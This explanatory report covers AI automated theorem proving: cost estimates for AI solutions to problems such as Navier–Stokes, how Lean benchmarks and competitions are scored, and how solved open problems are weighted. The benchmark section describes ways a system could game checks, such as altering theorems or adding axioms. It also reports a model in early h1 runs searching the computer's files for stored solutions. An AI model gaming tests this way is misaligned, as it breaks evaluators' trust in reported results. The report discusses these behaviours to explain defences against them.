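Other campaigns suggest that r is often greater than 1, because failed attempts tend to run until they reach their limit. In Adamczewski and Bloom's single-attempt run, a failure cost more than twice as much as either of the two solutions that counted. Goedel-Architect's failures on PutnamBench cost five times as much as its successes. But OpenAI may have set a tighter limit, since three hours is short compared with the runs in these campaigns.

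The result also depends on using 372 as the number of successes. A family can contain several manuscripts, and one manuscript may settle more than one of the original problems. If each of the 722 manuscripts counts as a success, the factor for r = 1 falls from 10.75 to 5.5.

Converting the hours into dollars takes some guesswork, because OpenAI has no list price for an hour of ChatGPT Pro. In Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, Astra's successful runs cost between $9 and $22 per hour. At those rates, three hours would cost roughly $30 to $65, and 32 hours roughly $300 to $700. The true cost may be several times higher if ChatGPT Pro runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, or if the internal model is more expensive than Astra.

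These figures hold only if the results are correct. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more, but a proof without a Lean version may still contain a mistake. OpenAI also published a procedure for revising the papers. If a tenth of the results were wrong and had to be withdrawn, the cost of each remaining one would rise by only 11%. Repairing proofs would add the cost of further computing and of the people who found the errors.

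### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, announced in 2000, include the question of whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

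OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began the work on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and on some related questions it expected to be easier. It told some groups of agents to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents soon solved one of the easier questions, about the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a fluid down.

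OpenAI's staff decided on this evidence that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to read. Later they used Codex, another AI tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and shared them with the others. They also switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway through. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

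The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI's executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is a rough check on the executives' figure.

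The real cost could be higher or lower than $6.5 million. The estimate leaves out input tokens, and 10,000 agents that read one another's messages use a lot of them. In the earlier example of an agent making 100 calls, output made up only 36% of the bill. If the share were the same here, the total would be about $18 million. The internal model was also more capable than Astra and may have cost more to run per token. On the other hand, OpenAI pays its own computing costs rather than its list prices.

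Unlike most of the smaller figures, the $6.5 million includes failed attempts, because it covers the groups that tried to prove the wrong answer. It excludes work on the other Millennium problems. If the whole effort were counted toward Navier–Stokes, the output would cost $15 million. Neither figure includes the Lean work or staff time.

The Euler result cost much less. If 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, each wrote about 148,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, 100 agents working for 50 hours would have written 740 million tokens, costing about $37,000 at Astra's output price. This estimate is rough because the number of agents on Navier–Stokes changed over time.

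### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist, guided internal versions of Claude for months to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, whereas OpenAI's effort lasted less than a week.

Outsiders can estimate little more than a lower limit on the computing cost. If each of the proof's 17 million lines of Lean takes 20 tokens and a model wrote each line once, the total is 340 million tokens, or $17,000 at Astra's output price. This leaves out the rewriting that any proof of that length needs and all the work of finding the argument. The actual cost was almost certainly many times higher and may well have been in the millions of dollars.

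### The costs side by side

The last column gives the cost per success, including failures, where the published figures allow an estimate. Entries with an "if" depend on an assumption about what failures cost.

| Case | Solved | Published cost | What the published cost omits | Cost per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 44 of 492 | About $10 per success | Failures | Unknown |
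| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS | 147 of 492 | $10 per success | Failures | $127 if each failure used its full $50 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős | 9 of 353 | A few hundred dollars per success | Failures; AlphaProof | $11,800 if each problem cost $300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, harder Erdős problems, one attempt each | 2 of 68 | $218 and $247 | Failures | About $10,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, same problems, all attempts | 5 of 68 | Over $220,000 in total | Staff time | Over $44,000 |
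| OpenAI, unit distance | 1 of an unknown number | Under $1,000 (outside estimate) | Other problems; Lean version | Unknown |
| OpenAI, August | 10 of an unknown number | About $2,000 in total | Other problems; papers; Lean versions | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October | 372 families from about 4,000 problems | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Failures | 32 hours if failures cost as much as successes |
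| OpenAI, Euler equations | 1 | None; about $37,000 from agent hours | Input; other problems | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | 1 | "Millions of dollars" | Training; other problems | $6.5 million for output alone |
| Anthropic, Riemann hypothesis | 1 | None | Everything | Unknown; at least $17,000 |

### What separates the cheap cases from the expensive ones

OpenAI reports that its ten August results used at most 6.7 million output tokens each. The Navier–Stokes solution used 130 billion, at least 19,000 times as many, and this ratio doesn't include any difference in price per token. The internal model that solved Navier–Stokes also produced the October results, in only a few hours each, so a newer model does not explain the difference.

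Running many agents at once mainly saves time. One agent working at the average speed of those on Navier–Stokes would have needed about 100 years to write as much as they did together. If agents work independently, running 100 of them for one hour costs about the same as running one for 100 hours. If they cooperate, they must also read one another's work, which saves money only if the shared ideas shorten the search enough. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' tests on nine Erdős problems, the full system, with its shared pool of partial proofs, was two to five times cheaper than the simplest version on two problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Cooperation therefore seems to save money only on problems that independent agents rarely solve.

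Human guidance can lower the computing cost by ending unpromising work early. Adamczewski and Bloom's tests ran without human intervention, and most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved. OpenAI's staff moved their agents off unpromising problems within four days. The Euler solution, which probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, helped them decide where to spend millions. The rumours may also have helped by suggesting that current systems could solve problems of this kind. Token counts don't include any of this guidance. Several months of a specialist's time would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is little compared with the cost of Navier–Stokes but far more than the $200 for an August result.

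The cost depends most on the problem's difficulty, which is hard to judge in advance. Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts, never for more than $271, and failed in 172 attempts at 56 other problems that the same mathematician had chosen by the same standard. Only three of the 68 problems were solved in some attempts but not in others, so for most of them the cost was either a few hundred dollars or an unknown amount above the budget.

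A problem's age and reputation also don't predict the cost of solving it very well. Erdős's first serious problem had been open for 95 years and cost $405 in one of the runs that solved it. A long-standing problem may be cheap to solve because it needs an unusual combination of known methods that nobody had tried, or expensive because it needs a long chain of new arguments, each of which can fail.

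Only one such campaign on Navier–Stokes has published figures, and OpenAI ran it in a hurry, with far more computing than a university could afford. A slower search with fewer agents might have found the same proof for less than the several million dollars this one cost, so the minimum cost is unknown.

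## How do benchmarks measure automated theorem proving?

Automated theorem proving means using computers to prove stated theorems. A formal benchmark consists of a fixed set of theorems, written in a language such as Lean, and a program that checks proofs. A system's score is the number of theorems for which it produces a proof that the program accepts, so no person has to grade them.

In Lean benchmarks, each theorem comes in a file where the word `sorry` marks each missing proof, and the system has to replace every `sorry` with a proof. A system could also get the file to compile by changing the theorem, redefining one of its terms or adding the conclusion as an axiom. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program called Comparator to confirm that a submission proves exactly the original statements, keeps the benchmark's definitions unchanged, uses only permitted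 axioms and passes Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel then rechecks each successful proof.

### Difficulty ratings and timed competitions

Benchmarks of this kind are older than Lean. Classical provers such as EQP, which settled an algebra question in 1996, derive consequences from axioms by fixed rules, without a language model. In 1993, researchers released a shared library called Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers (TPTP) to compare such programs. *The Dependently Typed Higher-Order Form for the TPTP World* (2025) reports that the library contains over 26,000 problems from more than 50 domains.

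TPTP's maintainers rate each problem's difficulty by running many provers on the library. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a problem has a rating of 0 if every prover solves it, 1 if none does, and something in between otherwise. The library keeps old ratings, which show when a prover first solved a problem, because its rating then dropped below 1. Falling ratings on the same problems indicate progress across the field. An assessment by TPTP covering 2015 to 2023 found stronger progress up to 2018 and then a quiet period.

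The provers also meet in a yearly contest, the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC). Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, sets out the rules for the 31st edition, in which 23 systems competed in Lisbon in July 2026. Every prover runs on the same kind of computer and has a time limit for each problem, never less than two minutes. The prover that solves the most problems with an acceptable proof wins, and average time breaks ties. A system called Vampire won every theorem-proving category, according to FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026). (FORSYTE is a research group that helps to develop Vampire.)

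Several of CASC's rules address difficulties that later arose in Lean benchmarks. Only problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99 are normally eligible, so a problem drops out once most provers can solve it. The organisers publish the year's edition of the library only after the contest has begun, and they favour new problems until these fill half of each category. They also shuffle the formulas within each problem so that no prover benefits from how the library presents it. The previous year's winners and an old version of the program Prover9 run alongside the new entries as fixed points of comparison.

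The time limit can affect how provers rank, because some benefit more than others from extra time. *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024) reports results on theorems from Mizar, another library of formal mathematics. When the limit was raised from 60 to 600 seconds, the prover E solved 11% more problems and cvc5 solved almost 50% more.

### From olympiad problems to research theorems

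The main Lean benchmarks are listed below, roughly from easiest to hardest, with leading published scores.

| Benchmark | Size | Where the problems come from | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 test problems | High-school competitions | 99.6% |
| PutnamBench | 672 | The Putnam competition for undergraduates | 672 |
| IMO 2026 | 6 | The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 |
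| FATE-X | 100 | Algebra at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond | 90 |
| Formal Conjectures, solved sample | 100 | Research problems with known solutions | 78 |
| FormalQualBench | 23 | Theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams | 14 |
| AutoformBench | 341 | 24 advanced courses and textbooks | 281 |
| lean-eval | Grows over time | Hard theorems, mostly with known proofs | 264 |

Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026) report in *SqueezeBench* that the top score on miniF2F rose from 29.2% at the benchmark's release in 2021 to 99.6% four years later, leaving one of 244 problems unsolved. Scores on PutnamBench rose similarly in two years. When George Tsoukalas (2024) announced it in July 2024, the methods he and his colleagues had tested could solve only one of its 640 Lean problems. By October 2026, Moalla and colleagues had solved 670 of the current 672 with h1 and GPT-5.5, in one run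 per problem, and Manrique and colleagues counted four systems that reported solving all 672.

The scores for the next four benchmarks in the table also come from h1, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 90 on FATE-X, while Leanstral 1.5, a model trained specifically for Lean, scored 34. Some of the FATE-X problems need concepts that Mathlib lacks, and Arnal and colleagues found that 38% of them introduce new definitions. Within FormalQualBench's official limit of four hours per theorem, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 theorems rather than 14. The Formal Conjectures problems are a random sample of 100 from a public collection of research problems in Lean. Mathematicians have already solved all 100, but a system still has to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

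These scores are probably already out of date, because OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol. The best evidence is AutoformBench, published on 26 November 2026. Arnal and colleagues gave nine models theorems from advanced texts, along with each text's prose proof. The models had to write the proof in Lean and build any missing definitions and lemmas, for at most $200 per task. GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the 341 tasks (82%), including 66 that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor any of the other seven models completed. Of the 60 tasks Astra failed, the other models completed only one.

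The hardest collection may be lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, whose organisers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of its problems at launch. In May 2026 Logical Intelligence listed a best score of 27 out of 55 on what appears to be an early version. By late November Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had solved 264 problems from a much larger set. The organisers usually left out any problem that another prover, Aristotle, could solve in a single query, which they acknowledge puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

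### An easy problem and a hard one

miniF2F includes the first problem of the first IMO, held in 1959. It asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is already in lowest terms for every positive whole number n. In Lean, the claim is that the greatest common divisor of 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 is 1. The proof is one line of arithmetic:

```
3 × (14n + 3) − 2 × (21n + 4) = 1
```

Any number that divides both the numerator and denominator of the fraction must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 1. Mathlib already contains every concept involved, so a system only has to find the right combination.

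One of the theorems that Axiom Prover proved for lean-eval is a 1960 result by the mathematician Frank Adams about spheres whose points can be multiplied. For example, the points of a circle are the complex numbers of size 1, and the product of two such numbers is another. The product changes smoothly as the points move, and multiplying by 1 leaves every point where it is. Adams proved that a sphere of dimension n has a continuous multiplication with a point that behaves like 1, at least up to continuous deformation, only if n is 0, 1, 3 or 7.

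The Lean statement of Adams's theorem takes only a few lines. The four cases where a multiplication exists are fairly direct, since dimensions 3 and 7 come from the quaternions and octonions, number systems with four and eight components. Ruling out every other dimension is the difficult part. Adams needed a long argument in algebraic topology, and a system must build whatever parts of the theory Mathlib lacks before it can write such an argument in Lean.

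Most of the work in solving AutoformBench tasks is also building the missing theory. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 accepted solutions, 73% introduce new definitions, and 94% of the proof code is supporting material rather than the proof of the target theorem. Astra's solutions also tended to be longer on tasks that fewer models completed.

### Why a single score can mislead

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems solve nearly all of it, so its scores no longer separate them. Saturation depends on which systems are being compared. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) still uses miniF2F and PutnamBench to test models with 9 and 35 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

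Small benchmarks have a different weakness. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Claude Opus 4.6 four times on FormalQualBench's 23 theorems, it solved 7, 6, 8 and 6. A lead of one theorem over another system therefore means little. The choice of problems adds further uncertainty. If the N problems in a benchmark are a random sample from a large pool, and a system solves a share p of them, the standard error of p as an estimate for the whole pool is

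```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / N )
```

The standard error is about 10 percentage points for a score of 14 out of 23, 4 points for 78 out of 100 and 2 points for 281 out of 341. Only the Formal Conjectures sample was drawn at random, so the other two figures are rough guides. Random variation between runs seems to matter less when attempts are long. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on 72 tasks, and each model had the same outcome all three times on 69 of them.

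A model may also score well because it memorized benchmark answers that were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Tsoukalas and colleagues published PutnamBench without Lean proofs to reduce this risk, but prose solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available. Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect because most leading models are black boxes.

Researchers have found partial remedies for memorisation, and the most convincing is to use problems newer than the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before the 2026 IMO, and the model solved all six problems in h1 for about $8 each. Six problems are a small sample, but the model cannot have memorised their solutions. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) tests models on a version of miniF2F with altered statements, where a memorised proof may no longer work. AutoformBench gives every model a prose proof, which reduces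 the advantage of having memorised one, although a memorised Lean proof would still help.

Models may also look for answers during the test. In some early h1 runs, the model used one of its Lean tools to search the computer's files for a stored solution. Moalla and colleagues had already blocked access to the internet and existing solutions, and they changed the prompt to tell the model there was nothing to find.

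Faulty formal statements can lower or raise scores, since a false statement cannot be proved and a badly written one may be trivial to prove. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a system that proved 12 of 14 olympiad geometry problems and found counterexamples to the other two as written. Experts added the missing assumptions, and the system then proved both. On PutnamBench, h1 at first missed two problems. One of them, from the 2013 competition, needed a correction, and h1 solved the corrected version.

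Scores are hardest to compare when they are based on different kinds of attempt. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that two older provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 47 PutnamBench problems at pass@1024 and 86 at pass@184, respectively. Those attempts are short, whereas a single successful attempt in h1 took as many as 1,123 rounds of work, each followed by a summary and a fresh start.

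A result can count as pass@1 whether or not the model works with Lean during its attempt, and the difference in scores can be large. Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 230 AutoformBench tasks as single requests, with no tools, no error messages from Lean and no chance to revise, and it solved six. When the same model could work in a loop with Lean, it solved 163.

### How to read a cost-success curve

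A cost-success curve shows how many problems each system solves at a given spending cap, so readers can compare systems under the same cap even when they make different numbers of attempts. It also shows what cap each system needs to solve a given number of problems.

On the solved sample of Formal Conjectures, for example, an unnamed prover from Google DeepMind solved 66 problems with a cap of $100. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same number with a cap of $25, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so with a cap below $9. The slope of the curve also shows how much raising the cap helps. Raising Gemini's from $25 to $150 added only seven problems.

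One system dominates another if its curve is at least as high at every cap and higher at some. Anyone choosing between the two for problems of that kind would then pick the dominant one, whatever the budget. The dominant system also costs less on average. To see why, suppose that a run stops when it finds a proof and that failed runs spend up to the cap. Let S(b) be the share of problems solved by the time spending on each has reached b dollars. Beyond that point, only the unsolved share, 1 − S(b), continues to cost money, so

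```
average cost per problem at cap B = ∫₀ᴮ (1 − S(b)) db
```

This is the area above the curve between zero and B, so it shrinks as the curve rises. In the earlier example, a system solved one problem after spending $4 and another after $30, but never solved the third. With a cap of $50, it spent the full $50 on the third problem and $84 in total. The average of $28 per problem is the area above its curve.

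Moalla and colleagues turn the area below the curve into a score from 0 to 100, which is higher when a system solves problems after spending less. In this example the score is 100 × (1 − 28/50) = 44. A system that solved the same two problems after spending $40 on each would score only 13, although both systems solve two of the three problems within the spending cap.

Dominance compares the total number of problems solved, so a dominated system may still solve a problem that the other one misses. In practice this is uncommon. Arnal and colleagues compared all 36 pairs of their nine models, and in 30 pairs the better model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. Dominance also applies only to the range of costs that researchers tested, so a system that trails at $200 per problem could lead at $2,000.

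The curves for two systems often cross, in which case neither is better at every budget. Moalla and colleagues found that, on 100 PutnamBench problems, Leanstral 1.5 was the cheapest way to solve up to 72, but solving more required Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 99.

The ranking of models can also depend on whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. On AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks than any other model at every budget above about 410,000 tokens. When the budget is in dollars, Astra shares the lead with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose tokens are far cheaper. On the 129 tasks that all nine models solved, DeepSeek typically cost about a fifth as much as the median model, while Astra needed the fewest rounds of work. If either company changed its prices, only the dollar results would change.

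### What PutnamBench still measures

The systems that solve all of PutnamBench differ widely in cost. Published averages range from about $18 per problem for h1 to $74 for Aleph, though they don't all include the same expenses. Aleph's most expensive problem cost $1,469, according to Logical Intelligence. Since the leading systems can no longer improve their scores, Moalla and colleagues regard PutnamBench mainly as a test of efficiency.

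A low spending cap can make the scores differ again. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested their proof-search program, *LEVER*, on 80 of the harder PutnamBench problems with a budget of $3 per problem. An agent that worked in one long conversation solved 64 of them at an average cost of $1.44. LEVER, which splits a theorem into parts and estimates what each will cost to finish, solved 77 at an average of $0.95 using the same DeepSeek model. The comparison may favor LEVER somewhat, because the researchers selected problems that had been expensive for a similar single-conversation agent in an earlier run.

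Efficiency on PutnamBench may not carry over to harder mathematics. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89% of PutnamBench for about $1 per problem, not far behind GPT-5.5, which solved 99.7% for about $9. On FATE-X, DeepSeek solved 43 problems with a cap of about $14, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at an average cost of $38. A configuration error had switched off the summaries between rounds in DeepSeek's FATE-X run, which probably lowered its score. Those summaries had raised its PutnamBench score by about 7 percentage points (44 problems), so their absence is unlikely to explain the 47-problem gap on FATE-X.

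## How is progress on open problems counted and weighted?

Open problems avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks like PutnamBench. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and harder problems always remain, so leading systems do not all end up near 100%. But it is hard to judge what a solution is worth, because a problem may have defeated generations of specialists or may be open only because nobody has seriously tried it. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems, for example by asking for an extremely distant digit of pi, and that most of them deserve no attention. A count of solved problems therefore means little unless readers know who chose the problems and how hard people had already tried to solve them.

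### The Erdős catalogue and October 2025

Thomas Bloom began his list of Erdős problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine, he half expected nobody else to use it. The list grew to 1,179 problems, which Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes as ranging from minor curiosities to central open questions.

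The catalogue's label "open" meant roughly that at least one mathematician had searched for a published solution and not found one. In October 2025 GPT-5 found solutions to ten of these problems in existing papers, and OpenAI wrongly announced that the model had solved them. The search was useful, since few people knew the solutions existed, but it added no new theorems. Google's Gemini later found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled another Erdős problem without the paper's author realising. Terence Tao has since set up a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to each problem and lists solutions found in the literature separately from new proofs.

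A count of new results therefore has to exclude any result that was already published, even a forgotten one. The count is always provisional, because an old paper can turn up years later. It also has to exclude answers to a different question, which are hard to identify when the original question is vague. Erdős problem 741 concerns the density of certain sets, and "density" has several definitions. AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's proof-search system, disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the same part was still open under a third, although the catalogue marks the problem as solved.

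### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Bloom has criticised the use of his own catalogue as a benchmark because its problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the amount of work already put into them. FrontierMath Erdős, his attempt at a better benchmark, is a set of 68 conjectures, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two. He chose the conjectures from 652 open problems before any of the test runs, so a solution's importance does not depend on how impressive it looks afterwards.

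Even when problems are carefully selected, related ones can be counted separately or together. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single insight could conceivably solve all seven. Three of the 68 conjectures come from one problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own conjecture. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so one discovery could add three to a score.

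Astra's two solutions gave it a score of 3%. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The score measures what a model can do alone in one attempt with $300, while the list includes anyone's work at any price. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August, so the list shows how quickly the field moved. The score is better for comparing models, at least until later ones train on the published solutions. Dropping the solved problems from later comparisons would avoid this but shrink the benchmark.

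### The open targets in Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, which supplied the previous section's sample of solved research problems, also contains open problems. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 of these, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it settled eight (3.4%). That rate is close to Astra's 3% on Bloom's selection, but the two rates don't show which system is stronger because the problems are so different.

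A plain count gives h1's eight results equal weight. Three concern integer sequences, and one of these confirms that each term of a sequence equals four times the previous term, minus the term three places back, plus the term four places back. Two more results come from *Written on the Wall II*, a list of computer-generated conjectures about networks. Another shows that a certain highly entangled state of nine quantum particles exists, which answers a question on a published list of open problems in quantum information. The last two settle variants of Erdős problems 138 and 337 rather than the problems themselves.

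The runs also exposed misformalisations, as with the faulty version of the Poincaré conjecture. A short disproof of a famous conjecture usually indicates a mistake in the Lean statement, and these disproofs do not count among the eight.

### FrontierMath's tiers

Epoch AI's original FrontierMath consists of difficult problems with known answers. Its successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began with 14 unsolved problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Most require finding a specific object or algorithm that a program can check. One of the first 14 was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check a candidate, but no known search method could find one.

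Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the problems into four tiers according to who would care about a solution:

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as a typical paper |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
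| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

The mathematicians who contributed the first 14 problems to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also estimated how much effort each problem had already received, with answers ranging from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100. They guessed that the person best placed to solve a problem would need between a few weeks and ten years of full-time work, depending on the problem, for an even chance of success, but warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

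Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price, the output from all four runs would cost at most $120 per problem. Epoch AI does not publish percentage scores, partly because it retires problems once someone solves them. Between 10% and 40% of the problems may also have no solution that the program can check, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

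The hardest question has been whom to credit. In August, a team of people working with AI solved the M23 problem, and one member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning. Epoch AI recorded a human solution. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with a solution by three people and Claude to a problem about a Hadamard matrix, a type of square array of 1s and −1s. According to the change log for its *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", in September and applied it to several earlier solutions. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions if a two-way split is needed. Relabelling can therefore raise the number of AI solutions even when no new problem has been solved.

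### First Proof's June round

The mathematicians who posed First Proof's questions already know the answers, so the questions are not open in the strict sense. For the June 2026 round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every system themselves, allowed 24 hours and no human help, and hid the systems' names from the referees. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only revisions minor enough that a referee would trust a specialist to make them without checking the result. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

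The last column is the total cost divided by the number of passes.

| System | Main model | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

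Moonshot received passing grades on the same five problems as plain ChatGPT and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed on two problems that the other systems all failed, at a cost of $712 and $313. Its approach to one of them differed from the human one and impressed the referees. It might have passed on seven problems if errors in OpenAI's API had not prevented it from submitting an answer to one that plain ChatGPT solved for $11. Technical faults also damaged Momus's run. Nobody tested asking ChatGPT the same question many times instead of using a harness. Ten attempts at every problem would have cost about $1,170, but someone would then have had to find the correct proofs among them.

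Checking the solutions was already a large part of the work. The costs in the table do not include the 30 referees, and Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The contributors had recorded in advance how long each problem took them, but these times were a poor guide to what the machines could do. The problem that ChatGPT solved for $11 had taken two mathematicians four to five months. Larry Guth spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on another, and no system made substantial progress on it. A third problem might take years for someone who did not know a recent paper by its contributor, Richard Schwartz. Three systems solved it by adapting the argument in that paper, sometimes line by line and without proper credit. Weighting problems by human effort would have given those three proofs a very large weight.

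The selection of problems also affects the scores. The contributors first tried their candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the final ten, so systems would probably do better on a random sample of research lemmas. The June scores are also out of date, because OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

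### Weighting by what mathematicians write about

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Damon Binder (djbinder) measures an open problem's importance by how often papers mention it, rather than by anyone's opinion. With help from Anthropic's model Fable, he counted mentions of each problem in the titles and abstracts in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical papers. He ranked the problems by these counts for every year since 1975 and marked when each was solved.

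| Rank by mentions | Solved 1975–2025 | Share solved per year | Solved since May 2026 | Share solved per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47 times |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems were solved in about six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Even if eight of the 32 solutions turned out to be wrong, the remaining 24 would still be six times the old record.

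Binder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, about one in five AI results is an explicit counterexample, compared with one in four for the problems people solved over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up about a third of each group.

His cost estimates, which he calls highly uncertain, cover only successful solutions. They average about $110 for nine ordinary problems, excluding Navier–Stokes, which he puts at $2.7 million. He worked from estimated arithmetic operations instead of list prices, which may explain why his Navier–Stokes figure is less than half the $6.5 million that its output tokens would cost at Astra's price.

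The speed-up is so large that modest errors in the ranking would not change the conclusion, but the details are less certain. A search of titles and abstracts works best for problems with a distinctive name, and it favours fields that publish many papers. It also measures attention rather than difficulty. People solved about 1% of the problems in every band each year, perhaps because the famous problems are harder but more people work on them.

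The figure of 96 for the top ten is based on only five solutions. If the nine problems solved in the top 30 had been chosen at random, five or more would have been in the top ten about 10% of the time. This evidence is too weak to show that AI does best on the most famous problems, and Binder himself suggests luck or extra effort as explanations.

The historical rate may be less reliable than the recent one. If Binder's search for candidates missed problems that people solved and stopped writing about decades ago, the historical rate is too low and the estimated speed-up is too high. Doubling the historical rate would still leave a more than 20-fold speed-up for the top 300 as a whole.

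### Weighting by what models consider important

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, used a different ranking to gauge the scale of OpenAI's October release. They report that the release includes apparent proofs of 90 (18%) of the problems on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to rank problems by importance. The models compare two problems at a time, taking into account the significance of a solution, its reach across fields, fame and practical impact. A statistical model combines these judgments into a ranking of 1,273 candidates, and the top 500 make the list. Judgments by OpenAI's models and by Claude have a weight of 1.00, those by GLM 0.95 and those by DeepSeek 0.90. ProofAtlas describes these weights as modelling choices, not measurements of accuracy.

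This method can include an important problem that has no catchy name, which Binder's method would miss. But models learn what is famous from the same literature that Binder counted, so the two rankings are not independent evidence. OpenAI's models helped judge the importance of problems that OpenAI's models later solved. ProofAtlas may also list a conjecture and a special case of it separately, so one proof can remove two entries.

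The 18% is not directly comparable with Binder's figures, which show that 95 of the top 300 problems (32%) were solved in six months, because his count covers every result in that period and the 18% covers a single release. Partial results make such counts even less certain. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI described 63% of its 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If only full solutions count, the total falls to about 234.

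### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose system A solves ten minor problems, each mentioned in four papers, and system B solves one major problem mentioned in 1,000. A weighted score adds up the weights of the solved problems, so B wins whenever the major problem weighs more than ten times as much as a minor one. Four plausible rules give these scores:

| Weight of each solved problem | System A | System B | Leader |
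|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every problem | 10 | 1 | A |
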